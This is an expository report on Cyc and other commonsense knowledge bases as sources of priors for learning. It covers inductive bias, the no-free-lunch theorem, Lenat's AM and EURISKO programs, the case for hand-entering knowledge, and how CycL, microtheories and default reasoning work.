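# Cyc and other commonsense knowledge bases as a source of priors for machine learning

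## Common sense, knowledge bases and why learning needs priors

Cyc (from "encyclopedia", pronounced "syke") is an artificial intelligence project whose staff write down everyday knowledge in formal logic so that a computer can reason with it. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984. He believed that a machine must already know a great deal about the world before it can learn much more or cope with situations its designers did not foresee. His theory is one answer to the general question in machine learning of what a system must start with to learn well from examples.

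Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that eleven years of work had produced about a million hand-written statements covering roughly 100,000 concepts. He also asked how far a simpler approach would get, and expected experience to settle the question. Thirty years later, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) judged in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that it had still not been conclusively settled. By then, neural networks had brought large advances on many of the tasks Lenat had wanted Cyc for, including machine translation and speech understanding.

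### Commonsense knowledge

Commonsense knowledge is knowledge about everyday things, people and events that people seldom state because they assume nearly everyone has it. Lenat's examples include that nobody eats while asleep, that other people's noses are normally visible but their hearts are not, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, whereas half a table is no longer a table.

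Textbooks and encyclopedias, even those for children, are unlikely to contain commonsense statements such as that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table, because telling someone this would confuse or insult them. Such statements are still useful because they apply to other objects. Someone who understands the difference can tell that half a lump of clay is still a lump of clay and that half a bicycle is not a bicycle, without ever having cut either one.

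Most of these statements are true only by default, meaning they hold unless something more specific overrides them. For example, a surgeon can see a patient's heart during heart surgery, and nobody can see anyone's nose in total darkness. Putting common sense into a computer therefore requires recording both the statements and the circumstances in which they hold.

### Knowledge bases, knowledge graphs and inference engines

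A knowledge base is a store of explicit statements about the world that a program can look up and reason from. Each statement, called an assertion, can be a fact about one thing ("Andorra is a country") or a general rule ("countries have borders"). Cyc's assertions are written in a logical language called CycL, and each belongs to one or more named contexts, called microtheories, such as a year, a culture or a work of fiction.

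The inference engine is the program that derives new conclusions from the assertions. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, use Andorra to illustrate the simplest kind of deduction. Suppose a user asks whether Andorra has borders, and no assertion answers the question directly. The engine can search for a rule whose conclusion has the right form, find "if something is a country, it has borders", substitute Andorra for "something", and check whether Andorra is a country. It is, so the answer is yes, and the two assertions serve as the explanation. An engine can also work forward from known facts, adding whatever follows from them.

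Many knowledge bases are simpler than Cyc. A knowledge graph consists of triples, such as "knife, used for, cutting", each linking two things by one relation. Programs can search triples quickly, but triples are limited in what they can express. Lenat and Marcus contrast "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The two would look alike as triples, even though all Swedes have the same king but not all the same mother. The best-known commercial graphs, such as Google's, mostly record relationships among real people, places and organizations. Chaudhri and colleagues point out that these graphs leave out everyday common sense.

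A language model works differently from all of these. It is a neural network that picks up a great deal of knowledge about the world by learning to predict text. The network stores this knowledge in its numerical parameters rather than in a list of assertions that a person could read and correct.

### Why a learner needs a prior

To generalize is to draw conclusions about unseen cases from seen ones. In a 1980 paper on the need for biases in learning, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner cannot do this by agreement with the examples alone and needs some further basis for choosing one generalization over another. Mitchell called this basis a bias, without implying prejudice or error. It is now usually called an inductive bias or prior, meaning anything that makes a learner favour some generalizations over others before it sees the data.

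A small example shows why learning needs priors. A learner has to predict whether a garden chair will get wet, given the answers to three yes/no questions: whether it is raining, whether the chair is covered, and whether it is Tuesday. There are eight possible combinations of answers. The learner has seen five of them, including every combination of the first two answers.

| Raining? | Covered? | Tuesday? | Chair wet? |
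|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no |
| no | no | yes | unseen |
| no | yes | no | unseen |
| yes | yes | yes | unseen |

Each of the three unseen rows could be "wet" or "dry", so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different functions fit the observations. On any one unseen row, four of the eight give "wet" and four give "dry". Seeing a sixth row would leave four functions, which would still split two against two on each remaining row. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) state the general result in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With *n* possible inputs, *k* possible outputs and *m* inputs already seen, *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions fit the data, and for any unseen input exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of them give each possible answer.

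If the learner is also given the rule that the third input never matters, only one function remains. Every unseen row has the same first two inputs as some row the learner has seen, so the learner can copy that row's result, which is "dry" in all three cases. Those answers are right, but the rule came from someone who already knew that rain falls on Tuesdays much as it does on other days, not from the five observations.

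A false rule would have determined the answers just as completely. If the third question were "Is it windy?" and the five observations stayed the same, the rule that the third input never matters would again leave a single function, which would predict "dry" for a covered chair on a rainy, windy day. But a strong wind drives rain under the cover, and the chair gets wet. The learner could not have discovered from the five observations that the rule was false.

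The best-known formal statement of the problem is the no-free-lunch theorem. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) showed that all learning algorithms have the same expected error on cases outside the training data, averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight. The measure of error must also treat the possible answers alike, as a plain count of right and wrong does. Researchers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, testing each on data held back from training and keeping the best. Under the theorem's conditions, keeping the worst would do equally well on average.

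How much this tells us about real learning depends on the equal weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since the next case remains fifty-fifty however many one has seen. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, not a claim about the world. On his account, what matters in practice is how well an algorithm is aligned with the problems it meets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also set out a weaker result that needs no equal weighting but still establishes the need for a prior: for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

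This does not establish what the prior must contain. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a general preference for simplicity helps a great deal, because real data have far more regularity than data drawn at random. They found that GPT-3, an early large language model, gave higher probability to number sequences that short formulas can generate. Similar networks did the same before any training, when their settings were still random. In the garden example, a preference for simplicity would pick "wet if it is raining and the chair is uncovered" whether the third question is about Tuesday or about wind. That formula is correct in the Tuesday case but wrong in the wind case.

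One remedy is to hold the prior loosely. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes restrictions, which rule some solutions out altogether, from soft inductive biases, which only rank them. A learner with a soft preference for ignoring the wind would change its prediction after one wet, windy day under the cover. Wilson gives a standard bound that shows how prior and data trade off. For errors measured between 0 and 1 and *n* independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ:

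error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √[(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

Here *P*(*h*) is the prior's weight on the learned rule *h* before any data came in. The larger that weight, the fewer examples the same guarantee requires. The bound holds whether or not the prior is true, but it is too loose to be useful if the prior puts little weight on the rules that fit the data.

### Systematic generalization

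Systematic generalization means correctly handling new combinations of parts that the learner has met in other combinations. Suppose someone who understands "walk twice" and "jump twice" learns that "to blick" means to clap one's hands. That person will clap twice the first time they hear "blick twice". *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a test of neural networks that uses a similar invented verb, "dax".

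The command is an unseen row like those in the table. A learner that had seen "twice" only with walking and jumping could take it to mean almost anything after "blick". People assume that "twice" works the same way with any verb. This assumption is also a prior, but it concerns how expressions combine and includes no facts about the everyday world, such as facts about hands or clapping.

### Four claims that are often run together

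Arguments about Cyc tend to slide between four claims, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the next.

The counting argument above shows that generalization needs priors, but one can accept this without endorsing Cyc. A researcher who builds almost nothing into a network still relies on the preferences that come with its design and training method.

**The priors must include everyday knowledge.** This further step is contestable. A preference for simplicity and the assumption about "twice" are both priors, but neither contains everyday facts like the one about tables. Human infants may begin with something in between. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that babies have biases toward tracking objects and inferring causes, which is far less than a million assertions. The windy day example supports the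 claim, because someone who already knew how wind affects rain would have got the answer right without seeing it happen.

Even if a learner needs everyday knowledge for some task, people may not have to write that knowledge down, because the learner might have acquired it through earlier learning. Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks with extensive prior training can have quite different inductive biases from networks that start from scratch, including biases that researchers used to think required explicit symbols. But learning a prior is also a learning problem, so it needs its own prior. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population of creatures, each born with a fixed function for answering questions. Those that answer wrongly die. If the first generation is spread evenly over all possible functions, the survivors of three days do no better than chance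 on the fourth. A learner therefore needs some prior before it sees any data, but that prior could be much more general than everyday facts.

**The knowledge must stay explicit when the system runs.** Developers could use a knowledge base to produce training examples for a neural network and then set the knowledge base aside. This is one form of knowledge injection, which means supplying a learned model with a knowledge base's contents through its design, training data or input. Lenat and Marcus want the assertions to remain available so that a person can inspect each step of an argument and its source. Their argument is about checking a system's answers, so it would hold even if a network without explicit assertions generalized equally well. Tests of behaviour also cannot settle how a network works internally. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) warns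 that researchers often confuse systematic behaviour with systematic internal representations. Explicit rules can still be wrong, as the rule about the third input was when the wind rose. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), on systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, calls for research into how far the benefits of such structure depend on the encoded knowledge being valid in the new setting.

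### The main views

Lenat thought people should write common sense down first, because "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows" and programs without such knowledge are brittle, failing absurdly on cases slightly outside those their makers prepared them for. Others would build in much less, such as the core knowledge of objects, agents, number and space that some psychologists attribute to infants, and leave the rest to learning. A third group, whose best-known member was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, holds that common sense is largely skill and involvement in the world, which no collection of statements can capture. The computer scientist Richard Sutton and many machine-learning researchers favour general methods that learn from data, arguing that building in human ideas about thinking has not worked in the long run. Late in life, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary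 Marcus proposed combining language models with an explicit knowledge base.

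## The case for writing common sense down first

The idea of giving a computer everyday knowledge in logical form is older than Cyc. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed the advice taker, a program that would store sentences in a formal language and draw conclusions from them. Users would improve its behaviour by telling it things, without knowing how it worked inside. McCarthy counted a program as having common sense if it could work out for itself enough of the immediate consequences of what it knew and what it was told.

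McCarthy's longer-term aim was a program that learns from experience as well as people do. He objected to one approach, letting a machine try arbitrary programs until something worked, because interesting programs are extremely rare and a small improvement in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in the code. He compared it to making random changes to an animal's blueprints, which would usually produce a wart or parts that do not fit. He concluded that a program should have a language in which useful changes are simple to express. In his view, a program can learn something only if a person could have told it that thing.

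That requirement concerns what a program can represent. Lenat came to think that how much a program knows also matters, after he built two programs that made discoveries for a while and then stopped.

### AM

AM ("Automated Mathematician") was Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford, finished in 1976. It explored mathematics with no data and no set goal. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding what to try and what is interesting. Each concept was a record with up to 25 fields, including its definition, its known examples and a numerical rating of its worth.

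AM kept an agenda of tasks, such as "find examples of this concept", each with a list of reasons for doing it. Each reason had a numerical worth, and the sum of these was the task's worth. AM repeatedly took the task with the highest worth, looked for heuristics whose conditions fitted it, and carried out their actions. An action could fill in a field, create a new concept or add a task to the agenda.

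One of AM's heuristics was to generalize any concept that had very few examples. Two sets picked at random are rarely equal, so a rule like this leads from "equal sets" to "sets of the same size", which is close to the idea of number. AM then reached the natural numbers, the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat watched the runs, and when he recognized a concept, he gave it its usual name.

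AM eventually stopped making discoveries. Lenat estimated that each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics and that each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, which would make the number of discoveries about the same as the number of heuristics. AM could create concepts but not heuristics, so the number of discoveries it could make was limited from the start. It fell back on elementary arithmetic and ended with a warning that no remaining task had a priority above 200. When Lenat added heuristics by hand, AM made some new discoveries and then stalled again.

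Ritchie and Hanna (1984) questioned how much AM had shown. They complained that its techniques were obscure, despite its impressive performance. They doubted that the program simply took the top task from its agenda, and suspected that vague wording in the published rules hid important details. One rule, for example, counted a certain kind of conjecture as interesting if it was "frequently used", without specifying how often. Lenat had not published the code, so nobody else could check.

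Lenat and Brown replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which followed directly in the same journal. They admitted some inconsistencies in the thesis and attributed other complaints to misreading. They wrote that the code behind phrases such as "not very often" was mostly trivial and that the English summaries had left out exceptions.

They also offered a new explanation of why AM had worked. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short program in the language LISP and made new concepts through small edits, such as removing an input or chaining two functions together. LISP, which McCarthy had designed, is so close to mathematics that these edits often produced another sensible mathematical concept. So part of AM's prior was in its programming language. McCarthy had asked for this in 1959, but it worked only for mathematics.

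### EURISKO

Lenat built his second program, EURISKO, to discover heuristics as well as concepts. He first tried the same kinds of edit on heuristics, but Lenat (1983) reported in *EURISKO* that the results were almost always useless, and often worse. In LISP, each heuristic was one large piece of code, and a small edit usually broke it. He therefore designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Changing one slot usually produced another meaningful rule. When a rule proved useful, its worth rose, as did that of the rule that had produced it.

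EURISKO worked in eight areas, including number theory and chip design, but it is best known for designing fleets for a war game. Lenat won the 1981 tournament with its fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, against opponents who typically had about 20 large ones. He won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, because he had looked over its work every morning, removed bad heuristics and added others. EURISKO could also edit the code that controlled its own operation, but Lenat wrote that this had "always resulted in bugs".

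EURISKO stalled too. To find new heuristics it needed heuristics about heuristics, and each of those stopped being productive after a dozen or so uses. Adding another level would only have delayed the problem. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that processor time had not limited EURISKO, which had run for several thousand hours. They blamed its small initial stock of knowledge, and compared it to a campfire that goes out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees to spread.

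This diagnosis was plausible but untested, since nobody had given EURISKO more everyday knowledge to see whether it would keep going for longer. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich considered AM's behaviour novel but called the program a methodological failure because no follow-up study had established what caused its successes and failures. Lenat's own explanation had also changed. In 1984 he and Brown stressed missing heuristics and the wrong language, but by 1987 he and Feigenbaum stressed missing knowledge of the everyday world.

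### The argument for Cyc

Lenat's case did not rest on these two programs alone. He also drew on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and on attempts to make computers understand ordinary language. The argument runs as follows:

1. Programs that lack everyday knowledge are brittle.
2. Learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows, so a system that knows little learns slowly.
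3. Understanding text requires the everyday knowledge that the system would be reading to obtain. Learning by experiment has the same problem.
4. The amount of knowledge needed to get started is small enough for people to enter by hand.
5. People should therefore enter it first. The system can then learn by reading and, when it has caught up with what humanity knows, by experiment.

### Brittleness

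Lenat and his co-author Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, began from what they called the Knowledge Principle. It holds that a system performs a complex task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it has about that task, including facts, concepts, methods and rules of thumb. Their main example was DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, each added source of knowledge cut down the number of structures that the program had to consider:

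| Knowledge in use | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| + how many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| + rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| + basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| + rules for interpreting magnetic resonance data | 1 |

The last set of rules did most of the narrowing, cutting more than a million candidates to one. But these were specialists' rules, not common sense. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 such rules are enough for competent performance in many narrow fields.

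An expert system can fail badly outside its field. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that is given the details of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses the car with measles. They also described a factory where someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realize that the machine can still cut large parts but small ones might fall through the hole. A typical scheduling program could not work this out, because its builders had left out everything about base plates that the experts did not normally need.

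Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed the Breadth Hypothesis to explain what was missing. Under this hypothesis, a problem solver must often fall back on increasingly general knowledge, or draw analogies to specific knowledge from distant fields, to act intelligently in unexpected situations. For example, an engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general electronics, then think of the current as water and look for leaks, and finally switch the device off and on or hit it. They called this a hypothesis because they had less hard evidence for it than for the Knowledge Principle.

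Lenat thought builders could not add just the everyday facts a program would need, because they could not foresee which ones those would be. In a late interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described driving behind a garbage truck that burst open and scattered bags across the road. He had a moment to decide whether to brake, swerve or drive over them. The bag straight ahead held household trash, which might include something dangerous. The bags to the left came from fast-food restaurants and probably held foam packaging and leftovers, so he judged them safe to run over. A driving program might need that knowledge once in its lifetime, and nobody would have thought to include it.

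### Learning at the fringe

The same store of knowledge was supposed to make learning faster. In 1985 Lenat, Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd took up computer scientist Marvin Minsky's suggestion that people learn something new by finding the most similar thing they already know and noting the differences. Children's mistakes show this process, as when a child asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car. A learner that knows more is more likely to have a close match, which leaves it fewer differences to learn.

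Analogy extends this to distant subjects. Suppose a system has matched medicine with warfare, so that bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If it has a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no matching medical rule, it can propose one and fill in most of the details itself. Someone would still have to find out whether the treatment works, but the system would have a specific idea to test, and AM and EURISKO had run out of those.

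In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) concluded that "the more you know, the more (and faster) you can learn" and, conversely, that a system with very little knowledge would learn very slowly. He reckoned that even EURISKO knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows.

Lenat and Feigenbaum drew this as a graph of how fast a system can gain knowledge against how much it already has. The rate of hand entry stays roughly level. The rate of learning from language starts near zero and climbs until it overtakes hand entry. Learning by discovery also speeds up, and it becomes the only option once the system reaches the limits of human knowledge. The curves illustrated the hypothesis and were not based on measurements. The 1985 article acknowledged that no one had yet built a system that learned from a large initial body of knowledge, and said that Cyc's future performance would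 test problem-solving by distant analogy.

### Why not start by reading?

Much of what a computer would need to know is available in books, but understanding them takes knowledge that the text leaves out. Lenat illustrated this with a sentence in which Mary pours water into a teakettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her teacup. Japanese has no single word for liquid water, so a translator must choose between a word for cold water and a word for hot. The right choice is cold the first time and hot the second, but the English word is the same both times and the sentence doesn't give the temperature.

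To choose correctly, the translator has to know that people put water in a kettle to heat it, that a kettle whistles when the water boils, and that the water is still hot when someone pours it out a moment later. This knowledge makes the choice trivial, and Lenat argued that without it, counting which words occur near each other would not help. Writers also leave out facts like these, so a system that needs them to understand books will have trouble learning them from books.

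The problem also arises outside translation. If a text reports that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened, readers can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about the death, though the text states neither. Lenat and Feigenbaum added that ordinary prose is full of metaphor. In a newspaper report they picked up that day, a company "lost" a legal "battle" and faced a "crippling" payment.

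Learning by experiment has a similar problem. A system with no background theory can generate endless generalizations but has no quick way to tell which are worth pursuing. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought this ultimately doomed AM and EURISKO.

### Priming the pump

Lenat's solution was to "prime the pump" by entering knowledge by hand. This made sense only if there was little enough necessary knowledge to write down. Early in 1984 he brought together about half a dozen researchers, including Minsky, to estimate how many everyday facts and rules people expect strangers to know. Their methods differed, but their estimates were all about a million. Lenat and Feigenbaum later published similar calculations. One was 30,000 encyclopedia articles times 30 entries each, or 900,000. In another, Minsky assumed that people store four lasting memories an hour until adulthood, or 800,000 over roughly 200,000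 hours. Lenat later estimated that tens of millions were needed.

Lenat and Feigenbaum guessed that a system could start learning from people once it had between 20% and 50% of the knowledge people share. They reasoned that people explain a new idea by comparing it with a familiar one. If useful comparisons are spread evenly over everything people know, a listener who knows 30% of it will recognize the comparison 30% of the time. After a few failures in a row, the speaker will give up. They had no data on whether useful comparisons are spread evenly, and said the way to find out was to build the knowledge base.

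By 1987, Cyc's staff were using encyclopedia articles mainly to find what the writers had assumed readers knew, although the project's name and first estimates suggest copying out an encyclopedia. They went through the articles sentence by sentence and recorded these assumptions. For example, an article might mention that coke is used up in turning ore into metal. A reader can infer that coke and ore must both be worth less than metal, since otherwise nobody would bother making it. The staff would then look for the most general form of the rule, in this case that the products of commercial processes are worth more than what goes into them.

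Cyc's staff also looked for common sense in what writers leave out between sentences. If one sentence reports that Fred Smith robbed a bank and the next that he received a 20-year prison sentence, readers assume that the police arrested him and a court found him guilty. The staff collected contradictions too. A tabloid once ran an article about a sighting of an ageing Elvis Presley alongside another about his ghost. The staff asked why both could not be true and arrived at a general rule that things are not alive and dead at the same time.

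By 1989 Lenat was confident that the plan would work and expected Cyc to be learning mostly on its own within about five years. But he later recalled that when he and Shepherd started work, they thought they had "little chance of success" and could see no alternative.

### Other routes to the fringe

The conclusion follows only if there really was no alternative. Any other way of bringing a learner to the fringe would do as well.

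An obvious objection is that young children start learning without first being given a million written statements. Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that babies do not start from nothing, because evolution has given them brains suited to learning simple facts about the world and senses that pick out edges, shapes and motion. They added that children take years to learn what they know. But what evolution built in need not consist of everyday facts.

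In 1989 Lenat listed two ways to reach a human-scale amount of knowledge. One, which he called "100% Natural", was to work out which instincts, skills and learning tendencies people are born with, build them into a machine with a suitable body, and let it grow up in the real world, playing, bumping into walls and going to kindergarten. The other was Cyc, and he described choosing it as an engineering decision. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum had written that understanding what babies start with was probably beyond twentieth-century science.

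Language models learn from text without a hand-entered knowledge base, an approach Lenat had ruled out. Stephen Wolfram, a software designer who had been sceptical of AM when Lenat described it to him, suggested in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that these models had picked up logic and a good deal of common sense from patterns in what people write. He suspected that they could now generate a great many of Cyc's statements, though they might be much less efficient than a system built on logic, and perhaps less reliable.

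This undermines the step from "understanding text takes common sense" to "a system cannot get common sense from text". A sentence about a whistling kettle may leave out the temperature of the water, but other texts mention steam, scalded fingers and tea left to cool. A learner that only partly understands each text can still combine what it gets from many. Lenat was right that simple counts of neighbouring words would not be enough, but he did not allow for a learner that could extract much more from the same text.

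This objection doesn't refute the claim that knowledge helps learning, since a language model may also learn new things more easily because of what it has already learned. The case for writing the knowledge by hand depended more on the technology of the time. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves called hand-crafting the fastest way to get knowledge into a program "in the 80's".

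## How Cyc represents and reasons about everyday knowledge

Cyc's staff needed a language for writing down common sense. They began with frames, a common format in the 1980s that resembles today's knowledge graphs. A frame is a record for one thing, with labelled slots for its properties. A frame for Austin might have a slot "located in" that contains "Texas".

Frames suit facts that link two things. Lenat listed five kinds of statement for which they were awkward:

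- relations among three or more things, such as Austin lying between Dallas and San Antonio
- beliefs and wishes, such as what one government thinks another wants
- general statements, such as that every married person married someone
- statements about other statements, such as who entered a rule and when
- statements tied to a situation, such as that a driver need not make eye contact during a conversation.

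By the late 1980s the Cyc team had moved to CycL, a language based on predicate logic. Logicians had developed predicate logic about a century earlier to make the structure of arguments explicit.

### CycL

A simple CycL assertion is a list in brackets. It starts with a relation, also called a predicate, followed by the terms that it relates:

`(isa Fido Dog)`
`(genls Dog Mammal)`

The first line means that Fido is a dog, and the second that all dogs are mammals. A general rule connects the two relations: for any types A and B and any thing X, if all As are Bs and X is an A, then X is a B. The inference engine can derive from these that Fido is a mammal.

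The words "for any" in that rule are a quantifier. A second quantifier, "there exists", introduces something without naming it. The two sentences about Swedes look alike as triples, but their quantifiers come in a different order. The sentence about the king begins "there exists a king such that, for every Swede", and the one about mothers begins "for every Swede, there exists a mother".

CycL relations can have any number of arguments. One assertion uses a seven-argument relation to record that narrowing a pipe raises the pressure of the fluid upstream. CycL also has functions, which build new terms from existing ones. `(LiquidFn Nitrogen)` stands for liquid nitrogen and `(BorderBetweenFn Sweden Norway)` for the border between the two countries, so people don't have to invent a separate name for each liquid or border.

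Each relation has limits on what it can apply to. The relation `biologicalMother` takes an animal as its first argument and a female animal as its second. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, 2006) gives the example "Julia gave birth to a prime number", which is grammatical but makes no sense. Its CycL equivalent breaks the relation's limits, so the software can reject it without a special rule about mothers and numbers.

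CycL can express statements about statements by placing one sentence inside another, as in "Casey believes that Lara performed the patient examination", an example from the website of Cycorp, the company that develops Cyc. It also has a quoting device that distinguishes a term from the thing it names, so that a statement about who created the term `Dog`, and when, is not read as a statement about dogs.

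Cycorp's *Technology Overview* (2021) claims that CycL can express anything people can say in English or Chinese, and that Cyc will draw whatever conclusions a person would draw from the same statements. The second claim is much stronger than the first. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the project had given up completeness of inference, the guarantee that an engine will find everything that follows from its assertions, to gain expressiveness and efficiency. Lenat and Marcus also doubt that English itself can convey what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, so a language that could express anything English can would still leave some things out.

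### Events as objects

Suppose someone wants to record that Martin Luther burned a papal decree in Wittenberg on 10 December 1520. A relation with places for the person, the document, the city and the date would do, until someone wanted to add the crowd. CycL instead gives the event a term of its own, and any number of separate assertions can then describe it. Matuszek and colleagues encode the burning roughly as follows:

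- The event is a social gathering.
- It took place in Wittenberg on 10 December 1520.
- Luther attended, and so did at least 40 university students.
- A second event, a combustion, was part of the first.
- The combustion destroyed a copy of the decree.
- Something that Luther did caused the combustion.

The ontologists, as Cycorp calls the staff who write assertions, had to add only a few new terms. The knowledge base already had an entry for Luther, with his dates and native language. It also had the concept of a social gathering, so the engine could infer that people were present at this event.

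The word "copy" matters because if the assertions recorded that the fire destroyed the decree itself, the engine could conclude that the text no longer existed anywhere. That would be like concluding that burning one copy of *Moby Dick* destroyed the novel.

### Truth by default

CycL has a compact form for "dogs have four legs":

`(relationAllExistsCount Dog anatomicalPart Leg 4)`

Dogs generally have four legs, but some have three. Because everyday rules have exceptions like this, every assertion in Cyc is either true without exception or true by default, and almost all are true by default. Lenat and Marcus point out that even the rule that every person has an older person as a mother must have exceptions, because otherwise there would already have been infinitely many people.

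An exception can apply to a whole type or to one individual. Penguins, for example, are a type that is an exception to the rule that birds fly. Exceptions can also have exceptions. Most teachers have sedentary jobs and gym teachers do not, but a gym teacher recovering from an operation may be sedentary.

At first, each assertion also had a number for how certain it was. But people knew only that one can very likely see another person's nose, not the exact probability, so anyone who entered 0.99982 was making up the digits. Builders of expert systems had already adjusted the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule slightly override another. Since any two numbers can be compared, such an adjustment also ranks the rule against every other rule, including ones its author has never seen. Lenat considered this unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands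 of rules.

The Cyc team stopped assigning numeric likelihoods to assertions except where it had real statistics. When the ranking of two assertions matters, an ontologist can add a third assertion that ranks only those two, such as "assertion A is less likely than assertion B".

### Microtheories

In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so Cyc's staff at first tried to keep the whole knowledge base consistent. They made each assertion as independent of its context as they could and put it in a common pool. Lenat said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it took about five years to accept that this would not work, because what people ordinarily say about the world is full of small inconsistencies. A table is solid when someone puts a cup on it, but mostly empty space at the scale of atoms. In cartoons, a coyote can die in one scene and come back in the next.

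Cyc now requires consistency only within each microtheory. Two microtheories can contradict each other, so the knowledge base can hold conflicting rules from two experts, or answer that there are Jedi in *Star Wars* but none in the real world.

A microtheory also saves repetition. "Fluorine is a gas" is true only at ordinary temperatures and pressures. The ontologists state that assumption once, for a microtheory about normal physical conditions, and leave it out of every assertion in that microtheory. Many shared assumptions go unstated. Two assertions about the same car accident share its date and time, but they also share details that nobody will ever write down, such as the position of every blade of grass at the scene.

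Microtheories are terms in CycL, so assertions can describe how they are related. What holds in the United States generally holds in Texas, and what holds in Texas generally holds in Austin, so staff can enter an assertion once, at the most general level where it is true. A microtheory can have several parents. The one for Canadian professional hockey inherits from those for Canadian sports, professional sports, hockey, the period since 1900 and the real world. Cyc has about 10,000 named microtheories, and functions can combine them to form more.

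The engine can carry an assertion from one microtheory to another, but it has to add any assumptions that the two do not share as conditions. "You can see people's noses" assumes adequate light, so in a microtheory about total darkness it becomes "if there is adequate light, you can see people's noses", which does not conflict with "you cannot see anything".

The same method could handle the garden chair from the start of this report. "A covered chair stays dry" could belong to a microtheory that assumes calm weather, so the engine would not apply it in a gale. But this would work only if someone had recorded the assumption about wind.

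### Weighing arguments

Because most assertions have exceptions, the engine can often find arguments both for and against the same answer. It collects as many as it can and then applies further rules to decide which to prefer. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Fred, a Spaniard who lives in the city of Vitoria. Suppose the knowledge base has these three assertions:

- Most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home.
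- Most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque at home.
- Few people in the world speak Basque.

The first argument supports Spanish as the language Fred mainly speaks at home, the second supports Basque, and the third is a weak argument against Basque. Cyc prefers more specific arguments to more general ones. Residents of Vitoria are a narrower group than Spaniards or people in general, so the answer is Basque.

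The second assertion is false, since most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home. Preferring specific arguments gives the wrong answer when the specific premise is wrong and the general one would have been right. The engine records each step and the source of each assertion, so a person who doubts the answer can find the premise that led to it.

When weighing arguments, people also prefer recent evidence to old, short arguments to long ones, and experts to novices. According to Cycorp, Cyc accepts neither a statement nor its negation if there are strong arguments on both sides and no way to rank them.

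### How a piece of knowledge goes in

Lenat and Marcus describe how an ontologist derives a set of assertions from a sentence. The ontologist reads "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know at once that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" were replaced with "roof", they would know that "its" refers to the barn. The writer relies on them to know that horses have heads, barns have roofs, and barns do not have heads.

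The ontologist then looks for the most general version that is still true by default. "Horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads", which Lenat and Marcus call a moderately good generalization. Following the pattern for dogs' legs, the CycL could look like this:

`(relationAllExistsCount Animal anatomicalPart Head 1)`

One assertion in Cyc leads to others. For example, a horse has only one head, and by default so does anything else that has a head. Two horses do not share a head, and a horse keeps the same one all its life. The head joins the body at the top of the neck, faces forward and is about a tenth of the body's size. These assertions remain true by default despite exceptions such as hydras and two-headed calves.

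A software tool helps the ontologist generalize a statement by moving up the hierarchy of types one level at a time, and the ontologist decides where to stop. For example, starting from "different horses don't share a leg", the tool can replace "horse" with broader types up to "physical object", and "leg" with broader types up to "physical part", which gives "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Going further would be a mistake, because different objects often share an owner, a price or a country of origin.

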